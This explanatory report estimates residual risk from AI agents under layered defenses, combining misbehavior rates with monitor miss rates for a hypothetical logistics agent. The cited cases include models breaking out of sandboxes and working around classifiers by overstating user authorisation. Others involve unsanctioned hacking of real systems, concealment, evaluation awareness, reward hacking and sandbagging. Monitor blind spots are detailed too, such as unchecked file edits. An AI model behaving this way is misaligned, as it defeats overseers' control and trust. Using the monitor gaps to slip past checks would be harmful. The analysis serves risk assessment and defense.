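# Combining agent misbehavior rates with monitor miss rates in layered defenses

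## Residual risk and the multiplication rule

Defense in depth means placing several safeguards between a hazard and the harm it could cause, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Nuclear plants, chemical works and particle accelerators depend on it. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), AI developers also combine safeguards during training, at deployment and after release to limit the damage when any one fails. For an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by acting through other software, the hazard is an action the agent should not take. The number of these actions that take effect depends on how often the agent misbehaves and how often the safeguards miss the misbehavior.

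Armed forces now have a practical interest in that number. Google is introducing agents across the Pentagon's workforce of three million, starting on unclassified networks, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). The US Defense Logistics Agency expects agents to relieve its staff of routine manual work. According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a Pentagon tool set called Agent Network will scan intelligence feeds and operational networks to offer commanders targeting options.

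*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends securing such agents with overlapping layers of controls. These include a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run, human approval at decision points, and the narrowest permissions the task allows. The same agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work, although the example below does not follow that limit. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to layer controls after OpenAI models, in a test with deployment safeguards deliberately off, left their intended environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers.

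Advice to layer defenses leaves open how much protection the layers provide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on the law, economics and security of these systems, complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." A short calculation can give the amount, and most of the difficulty is in knowing when that calculation applies.

### An agent and three layers

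A hypothetical agent on a military logistics network reroutes shipments, releases stock, places orders and amends delivery records. It takes N = 1,000,000 consequential actions a year, meaning actions that change something outside the agent itself. The agent's misbehavior rate, p, is the share of those actions that are harmful or unauthorized, before any safeguard intervenes. Here p = 0.001, which gives 1,000 such actions a year. Each counts equally, whether it results from a blunder, an instruction planted by an outsider or a deliberate choice by the agent.

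A layer is any check or limit that can stop a harmful action or prevent its effect, and the example has three. A layer's miss rate, m, is the share of harmful actions it fails to stop.

| Layer | What it is | Miss rate | Misses alone, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor | A separate AI model that reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and flags or blocks suspicious ones | m1 = 0.1 | 100 |
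| Human reviewer | A person who approves or refuses each action | m2 = 0.2 | 200 |
| Permission limit | A fixed technical rule on what the agent can reach or do, whatever it intends | m3 = 0.1 | 100 |

The last column gives each layer's solo rate, the share of all 1,000 harmful actions it would let through if the other two layers were switched off. The figures are rounded to keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe a real system.

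The joint miss rate, J, is the share of harmful actions that every layer misses. The residual rate is the share of *all* actions that are harmful and get past every layer. Since an action has to be harmful before anyone can miss it as harmful, the two are related by

residual rate = p × J

and the expected number of harmful actions that take effect in a year is N × p × J.

### The chain rule

J is the hard part, because it concerns the layers together and the table lists them one at a time. The way to split it up is to follow the harmful actions down the line. Let A be the number of harmful actions in a year, B the number of those that the monitor misses, C the number that the monitor and the reviewer both miss, and D the number that all three miss. Then

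J = D/A = (B/A) × (C/B) × (D/C)

because B and C cancel. In words, the joint miss rate is the monitor's miss rate, times the reviewer's miss rate *on what the monitor missed*, times the permission limit's miss rate *on what both of them missed*. Probability textbooks call this the chain rule and write it

J = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × P(M3 | M1 and M2)

where M1 stands for "the monitor misses", the bar means "given that", and every probability refers to harmful actions only. Nothing about the layers has to be assumed for this to hold. It is true of good layers and bad ones, of layers built on the same model and of layers that have nothing in common. (If B or C is zero, some layer or pair of layers has stopped everything and J is simply zero.) Taking the layers in a different order changes the individual factors and leaves J the same.

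The multiplication rule is a different statement:

J = m1 × m2 × m3

The multiplication rule comes from the chain rule by replacing each layer's conditional rate with its solo rate. The reviewer's miss rate on what the monitor missed becomes the reviewer's miss rate on everything, and likewise for the permission limit. This replacement assumes the layers are independent, meaning that knowing an action got past the monitor doesn't change the probability that the reviewer will catch it.

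The independence assumption applies only to harmful actions. Across all million actions, the monitor's flags and the reviewer's refusals should be correlated, since both are meant to respond to harm, and this doesn't violate the assumption. The last factor in the chain rule also requires the permission limit's misses to be independent of the other two layers' combined misses, which checking the layers in pairs can't establish.

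### The baseline: two harmful actions a year

This example assumes that the layers fail independently. The agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions a year. The monitor misses a tenth of them, leaving 100. The reviewer misses a fifth of those, leaving 20, and the permission limit lets a tenth of the 20 through, so two harmful actions a year take effect. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the residual rate is 0.001 × 0.002, or two in a million.

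Other fields use the same product. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) applies it to the protective systems of the Large Hadron Collider, multiplying the probability that an unprotected fault would lead to damage by the failure rate of each barrier. It is also the core of layer of protection analysis, which the chemical industry uses to judge whether a plant has enough safeguards. The analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of an initiating event by each safeguard's probability of failing when called on (Primatech, *Layers of protection analysis*). The 1,000 attempts in the example correspond to the initiating event. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom originated the method, say in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that it yields only an order-of-magnitude approximation, even under its own strict rules. The 2 in the example is also an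 order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

Two a year is also an average, which is different from the chance that anything gets through at all. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives a formula for that chance. In the terms used here, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − J)^K, which comes to about 86 percent with J = 0.002 and K = 1,000. The formula requires the additional assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently of one another. If the misses came in bunches, say twenty in one year out of ten and none in the other nine, the average would still be two a year, but the chance of any in a given year would drop to 10 percent. Bunched misses may well be worse for a logistics network.

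The same paper simplifies the calculation by giving every defense the average miss rate, and shows that this overestimates the risk. The three rates here average 0.133, and cubing that average gives about 2.4 harmful actions a year, compared with 2 from multiplying the separate rates. The overestimate grows as the rates spread apart. In the paper's extreme case, one defense never fails and the other always fails, so their average miss rate is 0.5 even though nothing gets past both.

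### Why anyone would stack imperfect layers

To hold the agent to two harmful actions a year on its own, the monitor would need a miss rate of 0.002, one-fiftieth of its current rate. The three layers together achieve the same rate, although each misses one in ten or one in five of the attempts that reach it. Safety engineers sometimes express this with a risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the miss rate. The three layers have factors of 10, 5 and 10, which multiply to 500, so 1,000 attempts result in 2 harmful actions. Even a fourth layer that missed half of what reached it would reduce the count to 1.

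Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, doubt that any single technique for training or designing safe AI systems can provide the extremely high reliability that a catastrophic risk calls for. Models remain open to jailbreaks (prompts that get around their safety training), and standard safety training has failed to remove hidden triggers planted in a model. Every technique also depends at some point on fallible programmers and hardware. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with one of them alone and ten times higher than with the single better technique. The same arithmetic applies to checks on an agent's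 actions.

That comparison shows most of why layering helps and why it shouldn't be trusted too readily. Another reason to layer doesn't depend on the exact product. Sakharov points out that a stack avoids relying on one physical mechanism. Electrical readings may reveal a magnet fault before the particle beam has moved much, and beam-loss detectors can still respond afterwards. In the logistics example, the permission limit works without reading the agent's text, so it still applies when a persuasive explanation gets past the monitor.

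False alarms also accumulate as layers are added. A layer's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks. When any layer can block an action, a harmless action has to get past all of them. If each of the three layers wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless actions, independently, the stack would block about 3 percent, or nearly 30,000 legitimate actions a year, while stopping 998 harmful ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that two filters wrongly block 4.9 percent of legitimate requests in its worked model, which uses illustrative settings.

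### What the figure of two assumes

The misbehavior rate p is measured per action, so the miss rates must be too. If a tester reports that the monitor misses 10 percent of harmful *tasks*, where a task runs to dozens of actions and one flag anywhere counts as a catch, that figure can't be multiplied by p. The rates must also refer to the same mix of harmful actions, because a miss rate measured on one kind of attack is little guide to the rate on others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models three layers that together let through 6 percent of attacks typed directly by a user (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). The same layers let through 42 percent of attacks hidden in retrieved documents, because the filter on user input doesn't check those documents. They let through all unauthorized retrieval, which only a separate access rule stops.

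A miss rate also has to cover the whole layer as installed. Bridges and colleagues report that several companies with chemical plants found their pressure relief valves failed between 0.1 and 2 percent of the time, while staff had left a neighboring shut-off valve closed, which disables the relief valve, about 1 to 4 percent of the time. The closed shut-off valve could therefore disable the layer more often than a fault in the relief valve itself. An outage, or a setting that someone changed and forgot, can disable an AI monitor in the same way.

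The example assumes that every layer has 100 percent coverage, meaning that it examines all of the agent's actions. Human reviewers would therefore have to examine about 2,740 actions a day, every day of the year. If they examined a random half, they would miss all the harmful actions in the unexamined half and a fifth of those in the other, for an overall miss rate of 0.6. The yearly count of missed harmful actions would rise from 2 to 6, even though the reviewers would be just as accurate on the actions they examined.

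**Any layer can stop the action alone.** The multiplication rule depends on this condition, because harm then requires all three layers to miss. In a chain where the reviewer sees only what the monitor has flagged, a miss by either one lets the action through, so misses add up instead of multiplying. The layer must also stop the action in time. Sakharov requires that detection, decision and response together take less time than the fault needs to become irreversible, and gives no credit to a reliable barrier that acts too late. If a monitor flags a diverted fuel shipment only after the convoy has left, this calculation counts it as a miss.

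Assuming that the layers' misses are unrelated turns the chain rule into the multiplication rule, but the solo rates cannot confirm that assumption. Suppose the three rates stay the same, but the reviewer is fooled by many of the same actions as the monitor. The reviewer still misses 200 of the 1,000 actions overall, but 60 of those are among the 100 that the monitor misses. If the permission limit then lets through a tenth of the 60, six harmful actions a year take effect instead of two. The three solo rates in the table are compatible with any yearly count from 0, if no action escapes all three layers, to 100, if the monitor and the permission limit miss the same 100 actions and the reviewer misses them too.

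People who stack checks on AI agents often estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the individual miss rates. By this reasoning, which Yang (2026) describes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a set of fixed rules that misses 13.4 percent of dangerous actions and an AI judge that misses 10.5 percent should together miss about 1.4 percent. Yang treats that estimate as a hypothesis to test, which seems right.

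Process safety engineers are stricter. Bridges and colleagues say that layer of protection analysis cannot be used if the layers aren't independent, and that the analyst must instead use event trees or fault trees, which trace the possible failures and their shared causes explicitly. They also forbid counting the same work group twice in one scenario, so a second operator on the same shift usually doesn't count as a second layer. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers as "almost" independent when all their parts are separate except that they share electricity or cooling water, or stand where one fire could reach both. On the logistics network, a single event log that feeds both the monitor and the reviewer's screen would be a similar link. An action missing from the log would escape both the monitor and the reviewer, however well each had performed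 when tested alone.

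## The misbehavior rate that enters the calculation

The 1,000 harmful actions in the logistics example come from assuming p = 0.001, a round number that was not measured. Any error in p changes the residual rate proportionally, so an agent that misbehaves ten times as often gets ten times as many harmful actions past the same layers. Published misbehavior rates for recent AI agents range from more than a third of test scenarios to fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the developers counted as misbehavior and the settings in which they measured it.

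### Harmful actions per what?

Developers report misbehavior rates per completion (one model response), per task, per test scenario or per transcript (the record of a whole run). The calculation needs a rate per action, measured before any defense layer intervenes, for an agent with the same instructions, tools and permissions as in deployment.

Suppose a planner reads that a model misbehaved in 3.1 percent of test scenarios and enters p = 0.031. The calculation then gives 31,000 attempted harmful actions a year for the logistics agent, of which 62 get past the three layers. But each scenario is a whole task, so the 3.1 percent is a rate per task. If tasks average 50 actions, the agent's one million actions a year make up 20,000 tasks, and it misbehaves in 620 of them. With one harmful action in each of those 620 tasks, p is 0.00062, and about 1.2 harmful actions a year get past the three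 layers. The planner's estimate is 50 times too high because it applies a per-task rate to individual actions.

The conversion is

p = q × h / n

where q is the share of tasks with at least one harmful action, h is the average number of harmful actions in such a task, and n is the average number of actions per task. It is easy to forget h. An agent that has picked up a credential it shouldn't have may use it several times, and with h = 4 the same 3.1 percent gives p = 0.0025. A common shortcut, q = 1 − (1 − p)^n, assumes that each action is harmful or harmless independently of the rest, which keeps h close to 1. Applied to the logistics agent, with p = 0.001 and n = 50, the shortcut gives q = 4.9 percent. An agent that gets 999 actions in 1,000 right would still misbehave in about one task in twenty.

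The counting rule affects the measured rate even within a single test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, runs some tests that split into branches, or alternative continuations of the same run. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, count an outcome in the last branch only, in any branch, or as an average over the branches. A model that misbehaves in one of four branches, but not the last, scores 0, 1 or 0.25 under these respective rules. The average comes closest to the definition of p.

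### What a weakened sandbox measures

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic tests what its Claude models do in a deliberately weakened sandbox. In results from November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The rate was 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

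Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described how Anthropic builds such a test. Siren gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task description may add urgency or include a request to search for something, but it never includes an instruction or permission to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the flawed one and protects real systems. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it ships with its products.

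Siren separates reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable justification. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios but used what they found without reasonable justification in 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Mythos 5 misused it in 25.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 percent. The 39 percent reported earlier for Mythos 5 is probably higher because it covers any use of outside material, justified or not. For the newest models, the choice of definition alone changes the rate by a factor of at least 13. Since p covers unauthorized actions as well as harmful ones, reaching outside would count wherever the rules forbid it, and the higher figures would apply there.

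Siren is well suited to comparing models because all of them face the same openings and the same bait. It can't supply p for a deployed agent, because it measures how often a model misuses an opening when it has one and a reason to use it, but not how often an agent in service meets that situation. If one logistics task in 1,000 offered such an opening, the agent would meet 20 of them a year, and at 3.1 percent it would misuse about 0.6 a year instead of 620. Siren also doesn't measure how often an agent sends fuel to the wrong depot because it misread a record.

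Small changes in deployment can also shift the rate. Anthropic found that a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) could cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 percent if it described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2 percent or less. An operator who uses such a prompt should therefore measure p with the prompt in place.

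Anthropic also combined the prompt with a tool for reporting holes and with auto mode, which checks each command before it runs. Together, the three reduced unjustified use to zero for five of the models and 0.1 percent for Mythos 5. These rates shouldn't be used as p because they already include the effect of auto mode, which is itself a layer. Multiplying them by an AI monitor's miss rate would count the same kind of check twice.

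### Rates from real use

Rates measured in real use don't depend on the artificial bait, but few developers publish them. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it launched further agents with their permission checks turned off. Together, these behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. If one completion were one action, a million actions would include fewer than 100 such cases, less than a tenth of the number assumed in the logistics example.

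That is probably the closest published figure to a deployment value of p, but it is too narrow to adopt. It covers only particular kinds of overreach, not ordinary mistakes, and only the cases that monitoring caught. If a monitor misses a share m of harmful actions, the observed rate is p × (1 − m), so the true rate is the observed rate divided by 1 − m. If the monitor misses 10 percent, the true rate is about 11 percent higher than the observed rate. If it misses 80 percent of a particular kind of misbehavior, the true rate for that kind is five times the observed rate. For this reason, UK AISI treats the cheating attempts that its AI monitor detects as a lower bound, even after checking the monitor against examples that people had identified by hand.

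Counting raw flags, by contrast, overstates the misbehavior rate p, so someone has to check the flags before using them to calculate it. In the logistics example, the AI monitor would correctly flag 900 harmful actions a year. If it also flagged 1 percent of harmless actions, it would add 9,990 false alarms, and an operator who counted every flag as misbehavior would estimate p at about 0.011, eleven times too high.

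The choice of denominator can matter more than either correction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a Claude model in a cybersecurity test got into the real systems of outside organizations, because a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access found three of them, a rate of one in 47,000 transcripts. The scan had missed some transcripts, including that of the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of one in 120 million.

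In a separate AISI hacking exercise, where the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Although these divisions are all correct, none gives p for a logistics agent. The 481 million transcripts include many runs in which the model could not reach the internet, which dilutes the rate. The 43 runs come from a single hacking exercise with cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic considers the behavior in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems plausible for a logistics agent, though it is a judgment rather than a measured rate.

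OpenAI has described misbehavior in real use without giving a rate. In a July 2026 report quoted by the blogger thezvi, it discussed an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. During internal use, the model had behaved in ways that OpenAI's evaluations hadn't captured. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model spent about an hour finding a way past its sandbox to post them there. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

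This complicates the earlier estimate of one opening per 1,000 tasks. How often an agent finds an opening depends partly on how long it looks, so a more persistent model can have a higher p in the same environment. A rate measured on short tasks, or on last year's model, may be too low. OpenAI took the model out of use, built new tests from what it had observed, and restored access under continued monitoring.

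### When the agent suspects a test

A misbehavior rate measured in testing applies to deployment only if the agent behaves the same way in both. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs in an AISI pre-deployment test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

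Models don't always write down their suspicion that they are being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. To find cases where it did act, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its automated audits. Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behavior, which anyone estimating p would need.

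There is evidence that tests can understate p and evidence that they can overstate it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, it behaved somewhat worse, cooperating more with misuse and deceiving more, as akulakov recounts. On that evidence, a test understates p. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the AISI hacking exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A model that misbehaves because it thinks no real people are involved might behave better in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise evaluators to treat such cases as important evidence of failure. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked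 directly, that attacking would harm real people.

Suppose a test of the logistics agent yields p = 0.001, and the agent suspects a test during 96 percent of its actions. If suspicion makes no difference, p in service is also 0.001. If the agent always behaves when suspicious, all the harmful actions come from the other 4 percent, so its rate when unsuspecting is 0.001 / 0.04 = 0.025. That rate would produce 25,000 harmful actions a year, of which 50 would get past the layers. If the agent misbehaves only when it believes the situation is fake, its rate when unsuspecting is zero. The suppression experiment found modest changes, so the factor of 25 is probably far too pessimistic, but nobody has published the equivalent measurement for Mythos 5.2.

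The same doubt applies to improvements between models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the hacking exercise, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognize the test.

Even a measured rate of zero needs careful interpretation. In other tests, UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from deployment data when prompted. The true rate could also be small but not zero, and an agent that chooses when to misbehave may not have a stable rate to measure.

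### Adding up the kinds of misbehavior

So far p has covered all harmful actions. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies as separate things that monitoring should detect, and a similar split suits the logistics agent. The agent makes an honest mistake if it misreads a record and sends fuel to the wrong depot. It overreaches if it uses someone else's credential to release stock because its own request has stalled. It does deliberate, concealed harm if it diverts a shipment and alters the delivery record to hide it.

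The cases Anthropic found in its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 were overreach, in which the model was trying to complete the user's task. The monitoring found no long-running deception. Concealment seems to be rarer. Early versions of Mythos Preview took actions they appeared to recognize as disallowed, and then tried to hide them, in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions, according to dadaam in *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*. One of those cases involved both overreach and concealment, because the model reached an answer by a prohibited method and then disguised the fact. For this calculation, such a case belongs with concealed harm, because what matters is how likely the layers are to miss it.

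If p_k is the share of all actions that are harmful in way k, and J_k is the joint miss rate for that kind, then

residual rate = p_1 × J_1 + p_2 × J_2 + p_3 × J_3

and the three values of p_k add up to p. The sum holds for any split in which each harmful action falls under exactly one kind.

The table below divides the 1,000 harmful actions by kind. The numbers are invented for a case in which no outsider plants instructions. Actions caused by planted instructions would need their own row. Within each kind, the layers miss independently, so J_k is the product of the three miss rates in its row.

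| Kind | Attempts a year | AI monitor misses | Human reviewer misses | Permission limit misses | J_k | Take effect a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | 900 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.0013 | 1.2 |
| Overreach | 80 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.0038 | 0.3 |
| Concealed harm | 20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.396 | 7.9 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0094 | 9.4 |

The bottom row has the same p and the same three solo miss rates as the baseline, but 9.4 harmful actions take effect each year instead of 2 because the layers tend to miss the same kind of harmful action. Concealed harm makes up 2 percent of attempted harmful actions but 84 percent of those that take effect. The permission limit performs poorly against concealed harm in this row because an agent that intends harm can choose actions its permissions allow.

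A planner who looked only at the total rate, p, would try to reduce the wrong kind of misbehavior. Halving the honest mistakes would cut p by 45 percent but the harm that takes effect by only about 6 percent. Halving the concealed harm would cut the harm that takes effect by 42 percent but p by only 1 percent, a change few tests could detect.

The concealed rate is also the one developers know least about. It is the smallest rate, the monitors used to count misbehavior are most likely to miss concealed attempts, and the rate is perhaps the most sensitive to whether the agent suspects a test. With no concealed harm, the table would give 1.5 harmful actions a year. Every ten concealed attempts add about four more.

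## What makes up an AI monitor's miss rate

The logistics example assumes a single miss rate for the AI monitor, one harmful action in ten, but a real monitor can fail in several ways. The harmful action may never reach the monitor, the monitor may classify it as harmless, or the alarm may come after the fuel has gone to the wrong depot. Each failure needs a different remedy, and a developer's published miss rate often covers only one of these failures.

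### From action to alarm

Let c be coverage, here the share of harmful actions that the monitor examines. Let d be detection, the share of those examined actions that the monitor flags. Let t be timeliness, the share of flagged harmful actions that someone or something stops before the harm occurs. The monitor succeeds only if it examines the action, flags it and does so in time, so

m1 = 1 − c × d × t

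This is the chain rule applied inside a single layer: each share refers to the harmful actions left over from the step before.

If c = 0.90, d = 0.95 and t = 0.98, 100 of the 1,000 harmful actions a year never reach the monitor. It examines the other 900, flags 855 and passes 45. About 17 of the flags come too late. The monitor therefore stops about 838 harmful actions and misses 162, a miss rate of about 16 percent. If the reviewer and the permission limit perform as before and all three layers fail independently, 3.2 harmful actions a year take effect instead of 2.

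Each of those components would look respectable if reported alone. Coverage matters most here because it is the weakest. Perfect detection would lower the miss rate only to 11.8 percent, while full coverage would lower it to 6.9 percent. The baseline m1 = 0.1 corresponds to full coverage, 90 percent detection and no late alarms.

Operators are more likely to know the share of *all* actions the monitor examines than to know c, and the two can differ a good deal. Suppose the monitor examines 99 percent of the logistics agent's actions, but a tenth of the harmful ones go through an old ordering system that sends the monitor no records. Then c is 0.90. Conversely, a monitor that skips only actions that can't change anything may examine a small share of all actions and still examine nearly all the harmful ones.

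### How much reaches the monitor

Few developers publish coverage figures. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, covers the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents up to July 21, 2026. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), Rein and Kaufman estimated that 99.2 percent of traffic from the coding agent Codex was eligible for monitoring, as was roughly 75 to 94 percent of the agent traffic that stronger models handled through a programming interface. If harmful actions were spread evenly over the interface traffic, even a perfect detector would have missed between 6 and 25 percent of them. OpenAI was already changing the system, and Rein and Kaufman did not evaluate the changes, so the range is a poor guide to current coverage.

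More figures may follow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how well developers oversee their agents' actions.

### A permission classifier on ambiguous tasks

The effect of incomplete coverage is easiest to see in auto mode, Anthropic's checker for its coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode replaces most requests for user approval with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action. This report counts the classifier as an AI monitor rather than a permission limit because it judges actions case by case, even though people call it a permission classifier.

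According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier checks operating system commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to the machine outside the user's project. Tools that can only read or search run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, but people can inspect them later through version control, which records every change. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

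Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts for running and maintaining software systems. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which systems the agent could touch, how much damage a mistake could do or how risky the step was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each one with an answer key. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the harmful actions. The classifier never received 93 of the actions because they were edits to project files. Among the 160 it did examine, it missed 70.3 percent of the harmful ones.

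These two miss rates are enough to calculate the coverage of harmful actions. Auto mode blocks an action before it runs, so t is 1. It stopped 19 percent of harmful actions overall and 29.7 percent of those it examined, which makes c about 0.19 / 0.297 = 0.64. Of every 100 harmful actions, about 36 bypassed the classifier and another 45 reached it and passed. Ji and colleagues emphasize the coverage gap, which was severe in cleanup tasks, where agents often worked through file edits and auto mode missed 92.9 percent. Over the whole test, though, weak detection accounted for more of the misses. Sending every action to the classifier would have lowered the miss rate only to about 70 percent, assuming it missed the same share of the additional actions.

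The false alarms make the result look worse, because the classifier flagged harmless actions about as often as harmful ones (31.9 percent and 29.7 percent of those it examined). With so few actions, the small difference probably means nothing, but a useful monitor would flag harmful actions far more often. On these tasks, a flag was almost no help in judging whether an action was harmful.

Anthropic measured a much lower miss rate in its own tests. The classifier missed 9 of 52 hand-picked real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized (17 percent), and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Only this false-alarm rate came from ordinary traffic, although Ji and colleagues describe the 17 percent as a result from production traffic.

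The two miss rates differ partly because they count different things. Anthropic defines its miss rate as the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, leaving out actions that skip the classifier. If harmful actions in ordinary use skipped it as often as they did in the ambiguous tasks, the full miss rate would be 1 − 0.64 × 0.83, or about 47 percent, which is still far below 81 percent.

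The choice of tasks probably explains most of the rest. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A request to tidy up a piece of work, for instance, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the work's history. Ji and colleagues built their whole test from instructions with unclear limits, so it repeatedly probes the classifier where Anthropic had already found it weakest. Anthropic's 52 cases may also have been easier than average, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which excluded harmful actions that nobody noticed.

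Ji and colleagues conclude that the two figures don't contradict each other because they reflect different workloads, which seems right. The logistics operator would need to know how often its own staff give ambiguous orders. "Clear the backlog at the northern depot," for example, might authorize rerouting ten shipments or canceling two hundred. If a fifth of the agent's harmful actions arose from orders like that, and the monitor examined everything, the two results would imply a miss rate of about 28 percent (0.2 × 0.703 + 0.8 × 0.17).

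Both sets of results describe the classifier in the spring. In an August test, it missed 11 percent of clearly dangerous commands, according to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14*. But file operations already allowed inside the working directory still skip the classifier, according to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compared approval systems for coding agents in October. More people now depend on that design because auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records.

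Anthropic's defense of the exemption is reasonable for software, where a developer can read the changes and reverse them. It is weaker for a logistics network, where an edited delivery record may send out a truck before anyone reads the edit. Anthropic says auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### What the monitor can recognize

Auto mode judges one action at a time, while other monitors read the transcript of a whole run. To test monitors of the second kind, METR (2025) assembled 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. Some transcripts show reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task, for example by changing the program that grades it. Others show sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability or sabotages its own work. METR's best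 monitors caught 87 percent of the reward hacking and 78 percent of the sandbagging while also flagging 5 percent of benign runs.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, the best auditors now caught nearly all the reward hacking, but they still caught only about 80 percent of the sandbagging, hardly more than the earlier models had.

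METR suspects that reward hacking and sandbagging leave evidence in different places. An agent that cheats on a programming task has to write the cheat into its code, but an agent that fails on purpose may produce the same output as one that tried and failed, and reveal its intention only in its reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning, monitors did about as well on reward hacking but meaningfully worse on sandbagging.

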